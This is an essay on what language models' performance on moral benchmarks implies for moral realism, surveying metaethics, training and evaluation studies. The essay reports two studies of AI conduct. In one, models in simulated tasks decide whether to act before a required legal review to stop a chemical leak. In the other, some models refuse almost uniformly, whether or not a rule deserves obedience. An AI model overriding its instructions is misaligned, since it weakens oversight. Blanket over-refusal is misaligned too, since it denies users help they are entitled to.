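# What Language Models' Moral Competence Implies for Moral Realism

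## The metaethical positions and how models learn moral judgment

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Philosophers in this field study what a person is doing when they call an act wrong, rather than which acts are wrong. Until a few years ago, philosophers could study only human moral judgments. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce moral judgments too, and on some written tests they match trained philosophers. They learned to do this largely by predicting text.

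In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar considers the possibility that models trained in different ways end up representing moral concepts alike, and asks, "does that imply anything about the grounding of those concepts?" The grounding of a moral concept is what it is based on, which could be facts that hold regardless of opinion, the commitments of people who value things, shared attitudes, or perhaps nothing. Lazar leaves the question open, and his own tests of models don't address it. He scores whether a model reasons sensibly to a conclusion within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that a dilemma has an objectively right answer, so a high score is compatible with every view of what morality is.

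### Six views of one sentence

Tom promised to drive a friend to hospital and went to the cinema instead. The friend's sister remarks, "Breaking that promise was wrong."

Moral realists think that she is describing Tom's act and that her description can be correct. They hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, Tom's act would still have been wrong even if everyone in his town, including his friend, stopped caring about broken promises.

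Realists disagree about what sort of fact this is. Naturalist realists think it is the kind of fact the sciences study. A naturalist might hold, for example, that wrongness is damage to people's wellbeing, or to the trust that cooperation needs, in which case a psychologist could in principle discover that Tom acted wrongly. Non-naturalist realists think that the wrongness is a further fact, which no science studies. Their best-known argument is from G. E. Moore, who pointed out in 1903 that one can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" can wonder whether triangles have three sides. Moore inferred that "good" does not refer to any natural property. Naturalists answer that people who know what "water" means can still wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of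 Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), few philosophers still think that one can rule out naturalism in advance. Non-naturalists also have to explain how anyone learns of the further facts, which is harder to explain when the learner is a machine that has only text to learn from.

Anti-realists deny realism in different ways. Constructivists agree that the sister's sentence is true, but they think it is made true by what follows from the standpoint of agents who value things, or by what people would agree to under a suitable procedure. They might say that Tom relies on other people's promises and so cannot consistently exempt his own, or that people choosing fair rules for living together would not choose one that lets someone cancel a trip to hospital for a film. Relativists hold that the sentence is true only relative to a culture, a framework or a person. On their view,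 it may be true by the code of the sister's community and false by another, and there is no further question of which code is correct.

Expressivists think that the sister is expressing an attitude or a plan, such as disapproval of what Tom did or a resolve not to treat a friend that way, rather than describing anything. Some expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, still want to let her add "and that's true", because they think calling a claim true does little more than assert it again. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that she is trying to state a moral fact and fails because there are no moral facts, much as chemists failed when they explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Error theorists can still dislike what Tom did as much as anyone else does.

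The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines realism more weakly than this, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Constructivists and many relativists can accept both points, so they count as realists under this minimal definition but as anti-realists under the robust one. Some self-described realists regard constructivism as a possible defence of their position, while others, such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch, think that making moral truth depend on us changes the subject.

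The difference matters for Lazar's question. If some finding about models made it more likely that moral claims can be true, a philosopher using the minimal definition would call it evidence for realism, even though constructivists already expected it. From here on, "realism" without a qualifier therefore means the robust view. This view allows moral facts to depend on minds in some ways. Tom's act may have been wrong precisely because it frightened his friend. Robust realists deny only that anyone's opinion about whether the act was wrong makes it wrong.

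### Supervenience

Almost all parties to this dispute accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If Tom acted wrongly, so did any man who made the same promise to an equally ill friend, knew exactly what Tom knew, and broke the promise for the same film with the same results. Someone who condemns one man and excuses the other, but can point to no difference between the cases, seems not to have grasped what "wrong" means.

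If N(x) is the complete non-moral description of a case x, and M(x) is its moral status, then supervenience is the claim that M(x) = M(y) whenever N(x) = N(y). Moral status is therefore a function of the non-moral facts, so there is a mapping from descriptions to verdicts that a learner could try to learn. The principle doesn't guarantee that this mapping is simple or that anyone could write it down. A language model also receives only a few sentences about a case rather than N(x), and those sentences often already contain the verdict in a word such as "betrayed".

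Supervenience also gives little reason to prefer one view over another. Naturalists explain it most easily, because they hold that moral properties are natural properties. Non-naturalists have to explain why moral facts never differ without a difference in natural facts, even though they consider the two kinds of fact distinct. Expressivists can treat supervenience as a demand for consistency in our attitudes, and relativists can accept it within each framework. For error theorists it holds trivially, because they think nothing is wrong, so no two cases can differ in wrongness.

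### From predicting text to judging cases

Developers train a language model in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over the whole corpus, these adjustments reduce the average of −log p(next token | text so far). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models whose data and code are entirely public. Their pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, from sources that include web pages and scientific papers.

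The procedure includes no moral instruction, but the text describes many moral situations. The word "betrayed" is a better guess than "grateful" after "When she learned that he had been at the cinema, she felt", and a model that favours it has learned something about promises. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more detailed example in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the finished story, David puts his ambition first and writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants in order to continue such a story well.

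Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model can simulate. A base model can simulate a vast number of them, and can continue a sermon, a forum quarrel or a villain's monologue with equal fluency. It therefore seems a mistake to ask what a base model thinks about Tom, since the answer depends on whose text it is continuing.

Researchers can still study what moral information such a model carries, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied probes to 37 snapshots of a small Olmo model taken early in pretraining. In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed by a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" against "greeted", and probes distinguished them with 76 per cent average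 accuracy after only 1,000 training steps. In another set, the differing words were milder and their moral significance depended on the rest of the sentence, as when a girl lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. Probes reached 70 per cent accuracy on these at around step 5,000.

The timing proves little, since the easier pairs are also easier for a program that only counts words. A transfer test on the fully pretrained model is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of sentence construction and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them. The probe scored 85 per cent, against 60 per cent for the word counter, so the model evidently combines words into something like a moral reading of the sentence. But the sentences in many pairs also differ in how much harm or unpleasantness they describe, and the probe may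 be detecting that as much as wrongness. Its success also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers a question.

Much of this research borrows its categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a sixth in some versions. Tom's conduct violates at least care and loyalty. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses six probes, one for each foundation. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, took a related approach with seven base models and their post-trained versions. They used short written scenarios to compute a direction in each model's activations for each of five foundations, then checked whether Reddit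 posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than a baseline of merely unconventional behaviour. The posts did so in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, though in the weakest cases the separation was only slightly better than chance. The directions already existed in the base models, and post-training strengthened some and weakened others.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from behaviour. It uses an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the set of moral labels that is most coherent according to a base model. Models trained on those labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels.

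So a good deal of moral structure is in place before anyone teaches the model to be an assistant, but it may not all come from ordinary human writing. Before their base model is finished, Ettinger and colleagues train it on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, in which they deliberately include examples of instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning. A base model trained this way may already have seen a fair amount of assistant-style text.

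Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. This can change the opinions a model expresses greatly and quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned the same small Llama model on each of two popular datasets and asked it about immigration. Tuning on real conversations between users and a chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Tuning on synthetic instructions barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Because the base model was the same, the difference came from the choice of examples.

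Next comes training on feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. People compare pairs of responses: one answer about Tom that explains why his friend had a claim on him, perhaps, and one that waves the matter away. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, a separate model that gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y). In a common version, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

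1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

so that a lead of two points corresponds to a preference about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. In the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, this stage changed expressed values very little with standard datasets, because the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same positions. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two clearly differed, it could change them a good deal.

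A language model can also replace the human judges, which is cheaper, but the trained model may inherit the judging model's biases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also works from a written statement of the values it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is that statement, and it describes itself as crucial to training. Marks and colleagues favour the view that all of post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can produce.

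For mathematics, developers can add a training stage in which a program checks the model's answers against known solutions, but no such program exists for moral questions like Tom's promise. A model learns about right and wrong from what people wrote, which answers people or other models rated higher, and what a company asked for.

Philosophers disagree about whether what models learn counts as moral judgment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Julia Haas and colleagues a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs for whatever reason, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Lazar thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, denies that they reason morally at all, because they predict tokens and cannot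 derive for themselves the principles they ought to follow. The appeal to prediction looks weak given what Lu says about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Lu is willing to credit AlphaGo with insight into the game, although it picks moves by calculating their chance of winning. If a system can have insight while only estimating probabilities of winning, a description of what a language model calculates cannot show that it lacks moral reasoning. Finding out whether models can derive and revise principles requires testing them.

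### When a finding supports a view

A finding E supports a view R when E is more probable if R is true than if R is false:

P(E | R) > P(E | not-R).

If R's rivals predict E as well as R does, E does not favor R over them.

Let R be realism, and let E be the finding that separately trained models all condemn breaking a promise for a trivial reason. The numbers that follow are invented. Someone begins undecided, with P(R) = 0.50, and thinks E very likely if realism is true, at 0.90. That sounds like a promising start for the realist. But this person also thinks E likely if realism is false, at 0.85. By Bayes' theorem,

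P(R | E) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51.

In this example, the finding raises the probability of realism by about one percentage point. If the models had disagreed, the probability would have fallen to 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.40, which is a larger change.

The 0.85 is an average over several views, and the figures below are one way of arriving at it.

| View | Probability before E | P(E given the view) | Probability after E |
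|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.514 |
| Constructivism | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.206 |
| Expressivism | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.154 |
| Relativism | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.080 |
| Error theory | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.046 |

Realism becomes more probable only because relativism and error theory become less probable, and constructivism and expressivism gain in the same proportion. Realism is still two and a half times as probable as constructivism, as it was before the finding. An argument can therefore count against some kinds of anti-realism but not others.

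Actual probabilities are much harder to estimate, because a metaethical view yields predictions about language models only when combined with an account of how people came by their moral beliefs. A realist may think that people noticed that betrayal is wrong and wrote it down, while an error theorist may think that evolution disposed people to resent betrayal and that they therefore wrote that it is wrong. On either account, the training data would contain much the same sentences, and a model that learns from them would condemn Tom. A finding can shift opinion far only if the rival accounts make it unlikely. If the 0.85 in the same calculation had been 0.30, the probability of realism would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75.

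## How well models judge moral cases, and what the tests assume

Most arguments from language models to metaethics start from the finding that models judge moral cases well. Researchers have tested this by counting how often a model agrees with most people's verdict, asking readers to rate its answers, checking its analyses against points philosophers listed, and looking for conflicts among its choices. Models do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. The tests rest on different assumptions about morality, which limits what a realist or an anti-realist can conclude from the scores.

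### Matching people's verdicts

ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, set the early pattern. It contains short scenarios under five headings (commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue), and a model scores a point when it chooses the label that people gave. A deontology item, for example, pairs a duty with an excuse for not performing it, and the model judges whether the excuse is reasonable. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to judge any action a user typed in. They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, *Incoherent by Design?*, 2026). Fraser and colleagues, cited in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reported that Delphi's verdicts leaned towards liberal Western views, putting autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

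Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in 2022 that predicting people's verdicts is not the same as doing ethics, and that the crowd-workers who supplied the verdicts did not represent everyone affected (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, *Beyond Verdicts*, 2026). *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) makes the first point with an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

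The analogy is convincing to anyone who already thinks that moral questions have answers independent of what people say. Some relativists would resist it. If a community's code determines what is wrong for its members, then a system that perfectly predicted the community's considered judgments would have learned the moral truths that apply there. So the objection that Delphi only predicts opinion depends partly on a view about whether moral truth is anything more than opinion.

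Recent models agree with people's verdicts about as often as people agree with one another. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three annotators relabel each of 500 ETHICS items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 chose the majority label 88 to 89 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88 per cent of labels.

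The annotators and the models also ticked the principles behind some of their verdicts, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. On the commonsense items, overlap averaged 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 among people. On the deontology items, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models reach the same verdicts on different moral grounds. The models do seem to cite somewhat different reasons from people, but people who agree that an act is wrong also disagree a good deal about why.

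### What readers prefer

A second group of tests uses readers' opinions instead of an answer key. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. They describe this only as perceived expertise. Readers may have preferred the model's moral thinking or its tone.

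Kilov and colleagues divided the task more finely, asking models and people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, give reasons why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 readers compared pairs of answers to twelve published vignettes. The six models, the newest of which date from early 2025, did at least as well as lay people on every part, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The differences were small. The scores come from the formula that developers use for reward models, so they can be converted into win rates. GPT-4o's lead of 0.33 in identifying relevant features means that readers would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. The lay answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of four to six for each vignette.

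Published vignettes may appear in a model's training data. Their writers have also done most of the work of solving them by choosing which facts to mention. Snoswell and colleagues put that share at 99 per cent. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote twelve new scenarios without morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these scenarios, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies it would win about 41 per cent of comparisons. The models still linked features to reasons and drew conclusions about as well as lay people did.

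The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, which readers rated no higher than the lay answers. Perhaps philosophers are no better than other people at analysing everyday dilemmas, or perhaps readers recruited online don't notice that their answers are better. If readers don't notice, their approval of a model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is good.

Models may no longer have as much trouble with noisy cases. Lazar describes a newer test with 1,000 generated cases, in which his group asked models to list the features of a clean version and of versions with irrelevant detail, an unrelated chat or deliberate distractions added. The lists largely matched, although a very small model failed completely. The test measures whether a model's list is stable, since it compares the list with the model's own answer to the clean version. Lazar considers this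 kind of sensitivity more or less solved for written vignettes, but allows that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

### Scoring analyses against philosophers' rubrics

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write a scoring rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas. They wanted to judge moral reasoning without relying on a correct verdict or on readers' taste. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3, for something that would badly damage an analysis, to +3, for something critically important. If Tom's broken promise were in the set, one criterion might be that the analysis mentions how much his friend was relying on the lift. A language model checks each criterion,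 and the score reflects the weighted share that the analysis satisfies.

The rubrics don't seem to favour one verdict over another. Two groups of experts wrote careful analyses of the same 30 dilemmas and argued for opposite conclusions. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. The published formula allows scores from −1 to 1, so these averages are not directly comparable with the models' percentages below, but even the experts evidently missed a fair number of criteria.

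The models Chiu and colleagues tested satisfied roughly four-fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against one another. Their scores were almost uncorrelated with their results in mathematics or coding, and the largest model in a family was often not the best. When told to reason within a particular theory, models did better with Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism (about 65 per cent each) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58 per cent). They can argue competently from theories that contradict one another, so skill at moral analysis need not involve knowing which theory, if any, is true.

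Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are. The philosophers wrote rubrics meant to list everything a good analysis might contain, whereas the models wrote ordinary analyses, which aren't expected to be exhaustive. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model write its own rubric for each of 100 of the dilemmas. The same automated judge that Chiu and colleagues had used then checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured.

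| Model | Score of open analysis | Human rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The top three rows support their case, since the frontier models could identify many considerations that they had left out of their analyses. But further down the table, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open analyses scored 18 points lower. Rubric-writing therefore doesn't measure what makes a strong model's analysis better than a weak one's.

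A likely explanation is that a model can list considerations, such as that Tom's friend was ill, that Tom had given his word and that another lift might have been available, without deciding which matters most or what would have excused Tom. Zhu and Lazar accept part of this. They say that writing a rubric demonstrates knowledge, and that organising the knowledge into a sound answer is a different task. It's also hard to say whether 89 per cent is below, at or above the human level without knowing how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would capture.

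Zhu and Lazar also compared what each side had left out. They chose the 100 cases in which humans seemed to have the most points of their own, and still found 5,748 criteria that only models had written, against 2,542 that only humans had. But about 45 per cent of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and many others concerned intellectual humility. Zhu and Lazar note that one might not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration. The models had only slightly more extra criteria than the humans about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, with 1,448 against 1,330.

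Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that the human rubrics are badly written. The instructions told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule, often by including extra conditions. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria more generally and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of the models' original analyses then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

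Part of that rise must be a correction, since an analysis shouldn't lose marks for failing to match one author's phrasing. But more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and the new scores barely distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the revised test no longer measures the harder parts of the job than that very small models analyse dilemmas almost as well as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar say that rubric-based methods can't test whether a recommendation really follows from the weighing of reasons. Still, their results make it hard to argue that models can't identify what philosophers consider relevant.

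### Whether a model's judgments fit together

A model could pass all of these tests by imitation. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* explains that a model may reproduce the surface form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Another good answer cannot rule this out, because a good imitation would produce it too. Researchers have therefore altered cases and looked at how a model's answers change.

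According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that incidental emotional context, which should make no difference, could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent even in fairly clear cases. This is compatible with Lazar's finding that distractions don't change which features models list as relevant, because a model may identify the same facts in both versions of a case and still weigh them differently.

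*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports larger effects from rewording alone. Its experiments put nine frontier models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is growing. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. The researchers tested each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, running each combination 100 times. With severity held constant, rewording could change how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points.

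A 99-point shift means that the model almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another, which goes beyond the wavering one might expect in deliberately balanced scenarios. This was the largest shift found, not a typical one, but no model was coherent across all three scenarios. The instability bears on supervenience, because the reworded scenarios describe the same case, and a model that responds to them in opposite ways is not following any function from the facts of a case to a verdict. However, the models were choosing actions rather than stating moral judgments, and some of the instability may arise between the judgment and the choice.

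Nokhiz and colleagues report that models also contradict themselves within a single ethical theory. They asked three models about the same scenario in several framings, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst combinations of scenario and theory, 78 per cent of the pairs contained a contradiction. All three models are small, so I would not rely on this figure for claims about the best systems.

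Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when one option improves. They took 100 outcomes, such as a person being happy for ten minutes, and wrote seven versions of each, ranging in this case from a faint flicker of contentment to the greatest happiness of the person's life. Models ranked the versions correctly against one another about 97 per cent of the time. Each model then chose 20 times between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. If more happiness is better, a model should choose the happiness at least as often at each step up. At two of the steps, GLM-4.5 Hybrid instead became less likely to choose the person's happiness over saving the alligator.

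The score is the share of seven-step sequences with no such drop, so a higher score means more coherence. Lazar's essay instead describes it as the share with a violation. MINT's web summary, *Incoherent Values?*, gives an average of 59.5 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 80.1 and the base model GLM-4.5 Base lowest at 10.1. Models usually scored higher when allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 41.3 to 58.6.

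The test is harsh in that a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 fails the whole sequence, even though the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. It is also lenient, because a model that always chose the alligator would pass, as its choices would never change. Many of the comparisons are also not moral in any ordinary sense. Still, the gap between 97 per cent and 59.5 per cent suggests that models can identify which outcomes are better but don't consistently choose accordingly when something else is at stake.

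Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked at whether models' choices match their stated reasons. They sorted answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent of people's. Most models chose actions that broadly fitted their reasons, but a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage.

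Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", which seems fair for the models whose reasons and choices diverged. Their broader argument is weaker. They treat the absence of a human-like progression through the stages as a sign that models have learned only the rhetoric. But a system that learns from adults' writing has no obvious need to develop as a child does, so the absence of that progression doesn't show that its reasons are fake.

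Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. His group found a failure of practical competence when it asked models to help get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two cases. Lazar attributes the problem to post-training rather than a lack of ability.

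Inconsistency isn't always a fault. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that departures from each can be justified if the model can give a recognisable moral or contextual reason. A person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument, for example, is inconsistent over time but has done nothing wrong. This defence covers some of the conflicts researchers have counted, but not a verdict that changes because a word was replaced with a synonym.

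### What the scores presuppose

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethics. Researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard in 52 of the papers, checked their consistency in 28, and considered in only ten whether the verdicts fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues want the field to rely less on "ground truth", because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems.

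In one place they call ground truth unattainable outside extreme cases, and in another they say that pluralism precludes it. A realist can accept the first claim, since doctors may reasonably disagree about a diagnosis even when there is a fact about which disease the patient has. The second would be a reason to reject realism about the disputed cases, but disagreement alone doesn't establish that claim.

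Researchers can run any of the tests above without assuming moral realism. Realism becomes relevant only when someone interprets a high score as knowledge of moral facts, and that interpretation requires a further premise for each kind of test.

| What the test measures | Examples | What a realist must add |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's verdicts | ETHICS; Machidon and colleagues | Most of the annotators are right |
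| Readers' approval | Dillion and colleagues; Kilov and colleagues | Readers prefer answers that are closer to the moral truth |
| Coverage of philosophers' points | *MoReBench*; Zhu and Lazar | Those points are moral reasons whatever anyone thinks of them |
| Coherence among choices | Ajayi and colleagues; *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* | Coherent judgments tend to be true |

None of these premises is absurd, and a realist may have good arguments for them, but those arguments can't rest on the score. If a researcher labels breaking a promise "wrong" and a model learns to do the same, the match can't show that the label was correct in the realist's sense.

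Anti-realists can describe the same results differently. A relativist can point out that nearly nine in ten of the experts who wrote the rubrics for *MoReBench* came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and conclude that the models have learned the standards of a particular intellectual culture. A constructivist can say that the rubrics list what people would have to take into account to justify themselves to one another. The coherence tests matter especially to those who think moral truth depends on what follows from an agent's own values, since it's unclear what follows from values that reverse when someone rewords the question.

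Poor scores also aren't evidence for or against moral realism. A model's confusion about a chemical leak doesn't show that there is no right thing to do, just as a faulty thermometer doesn't show that there is no temperature. The confusion does weaken any argument that treats the model as a reliable detector of moral facts.

Both sides can accept roughly this description of current models. When most people agree about a case like Tom's, a model given a short written account of it usually reaches the same verdict. Models can name most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant, and readers find their explanations about as good as people's. They are less reliable at deciding which considerations should prevail, and in hard cases their choices can depend on details of wording that nobody thinks matter.

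## The argument that a learnable morality must have a pattern

Nobody gives a language model a rule for telling wrong acts from permissible ones. Its training text contains a finite number of cases, but after training it can usually match people's verdicts on new clear cases. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from the same ability in people that wrong acts must share a pattern in their non-moral features. Naturalist realists need a pattern of this kind, since they think wrongness is a natural property that all wrong acts have.

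### From learning a word to finding a pattern

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their reasoning before criticising it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People learn a moral word such as "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases share a pattern, which people have picked up from the examples.
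4. Moral words apply to acts because of the acts' non-moral features.
5. The pattern therefore lies in those non-moral features.

Supervenience alone does not imply that morality has a pattern. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe a case completely, so that there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible cases, and that someone decides the verdict on each by tossing a coin. Supervenience holds, because any two cases with the same description have the same verdict. But a student who memorised 5,000 of the verdicts would do no better than chance on the rest. If people do much better than chance on new cases, moral verdicts can't be patternless in this way.

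The argument depends mostly on what people can learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), even philosophers who start from supervenience accept that they need further premises about language or knowledge. Particularists and generalists also agree that a complete table of cases and verdicts would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

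The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game might still have at least one feature from some list, and they count that as a pattern. Wrong acts might likewise each involve at least one item from a long list that includes injury, deception and broken promises, even if no single item appears in every case.

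### What particularists deny

Jackson, Pettit and Smith were attacking the shapelessness thesis, which holds that the things covered by a moral term share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. John McDowell suggested that someone could list every act to which a community applies a moral term and still find no non-moral way of grouping just those acts. He thought they would have to share the community's concerns to apply the term to new cases. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man dancing in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious.

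This thesis is closely associated with moral particularism, the view that moral judgment needs no general principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, starts from the idea that a consideration can count in favour of one act and against another. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral the same fact may be a reason to keep quiet. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that particularists must accept shapelessness, because any non-moral pattern among right acts would supply a principle. Dancy denies that his view depends on shapelessness.

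Dancy's denial is easier to understand if we distinguish two strengths of the shapelessness thesis. Modest shapelessness is the claim that no principle short enough to state captures the pattern. Strong shapelessness is the claim that there is no non-moral pattern, however complicated, that a learner could use to judge new cases. Someone who thinks principles are useless in practice needs only the modest claim.

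### Guarini's networks

Dancy replied to the objection about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), and suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Paul Churchland takes a similar view in *Rules*. He thinks a brain could not pick out the relevant rules from a vast store and apply them in time to act.

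The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion by building such networks. His Moral Case Classifier receives a case one phrase at a time and uses 24 "hidden" units, between its input and its output, to keep a running record of what it has processed. In each case, Jack kills Jill or lets her die, or Jill does the same to Jack, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. Training worked far better when he corrected the network's verdict after each phrase than when he did so only at the end of the case.

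Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's example in which kidnappers connect a person to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die as permissible, and killing as impermissible, when the purpose is to escape a burden that others have imposed. It gave the intended verdict on all 66 new cases of these two kinds. It also classified plain killing as impermissible, though he had never directly trained it on that. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the escape from the burden, the network's output was "permissible".

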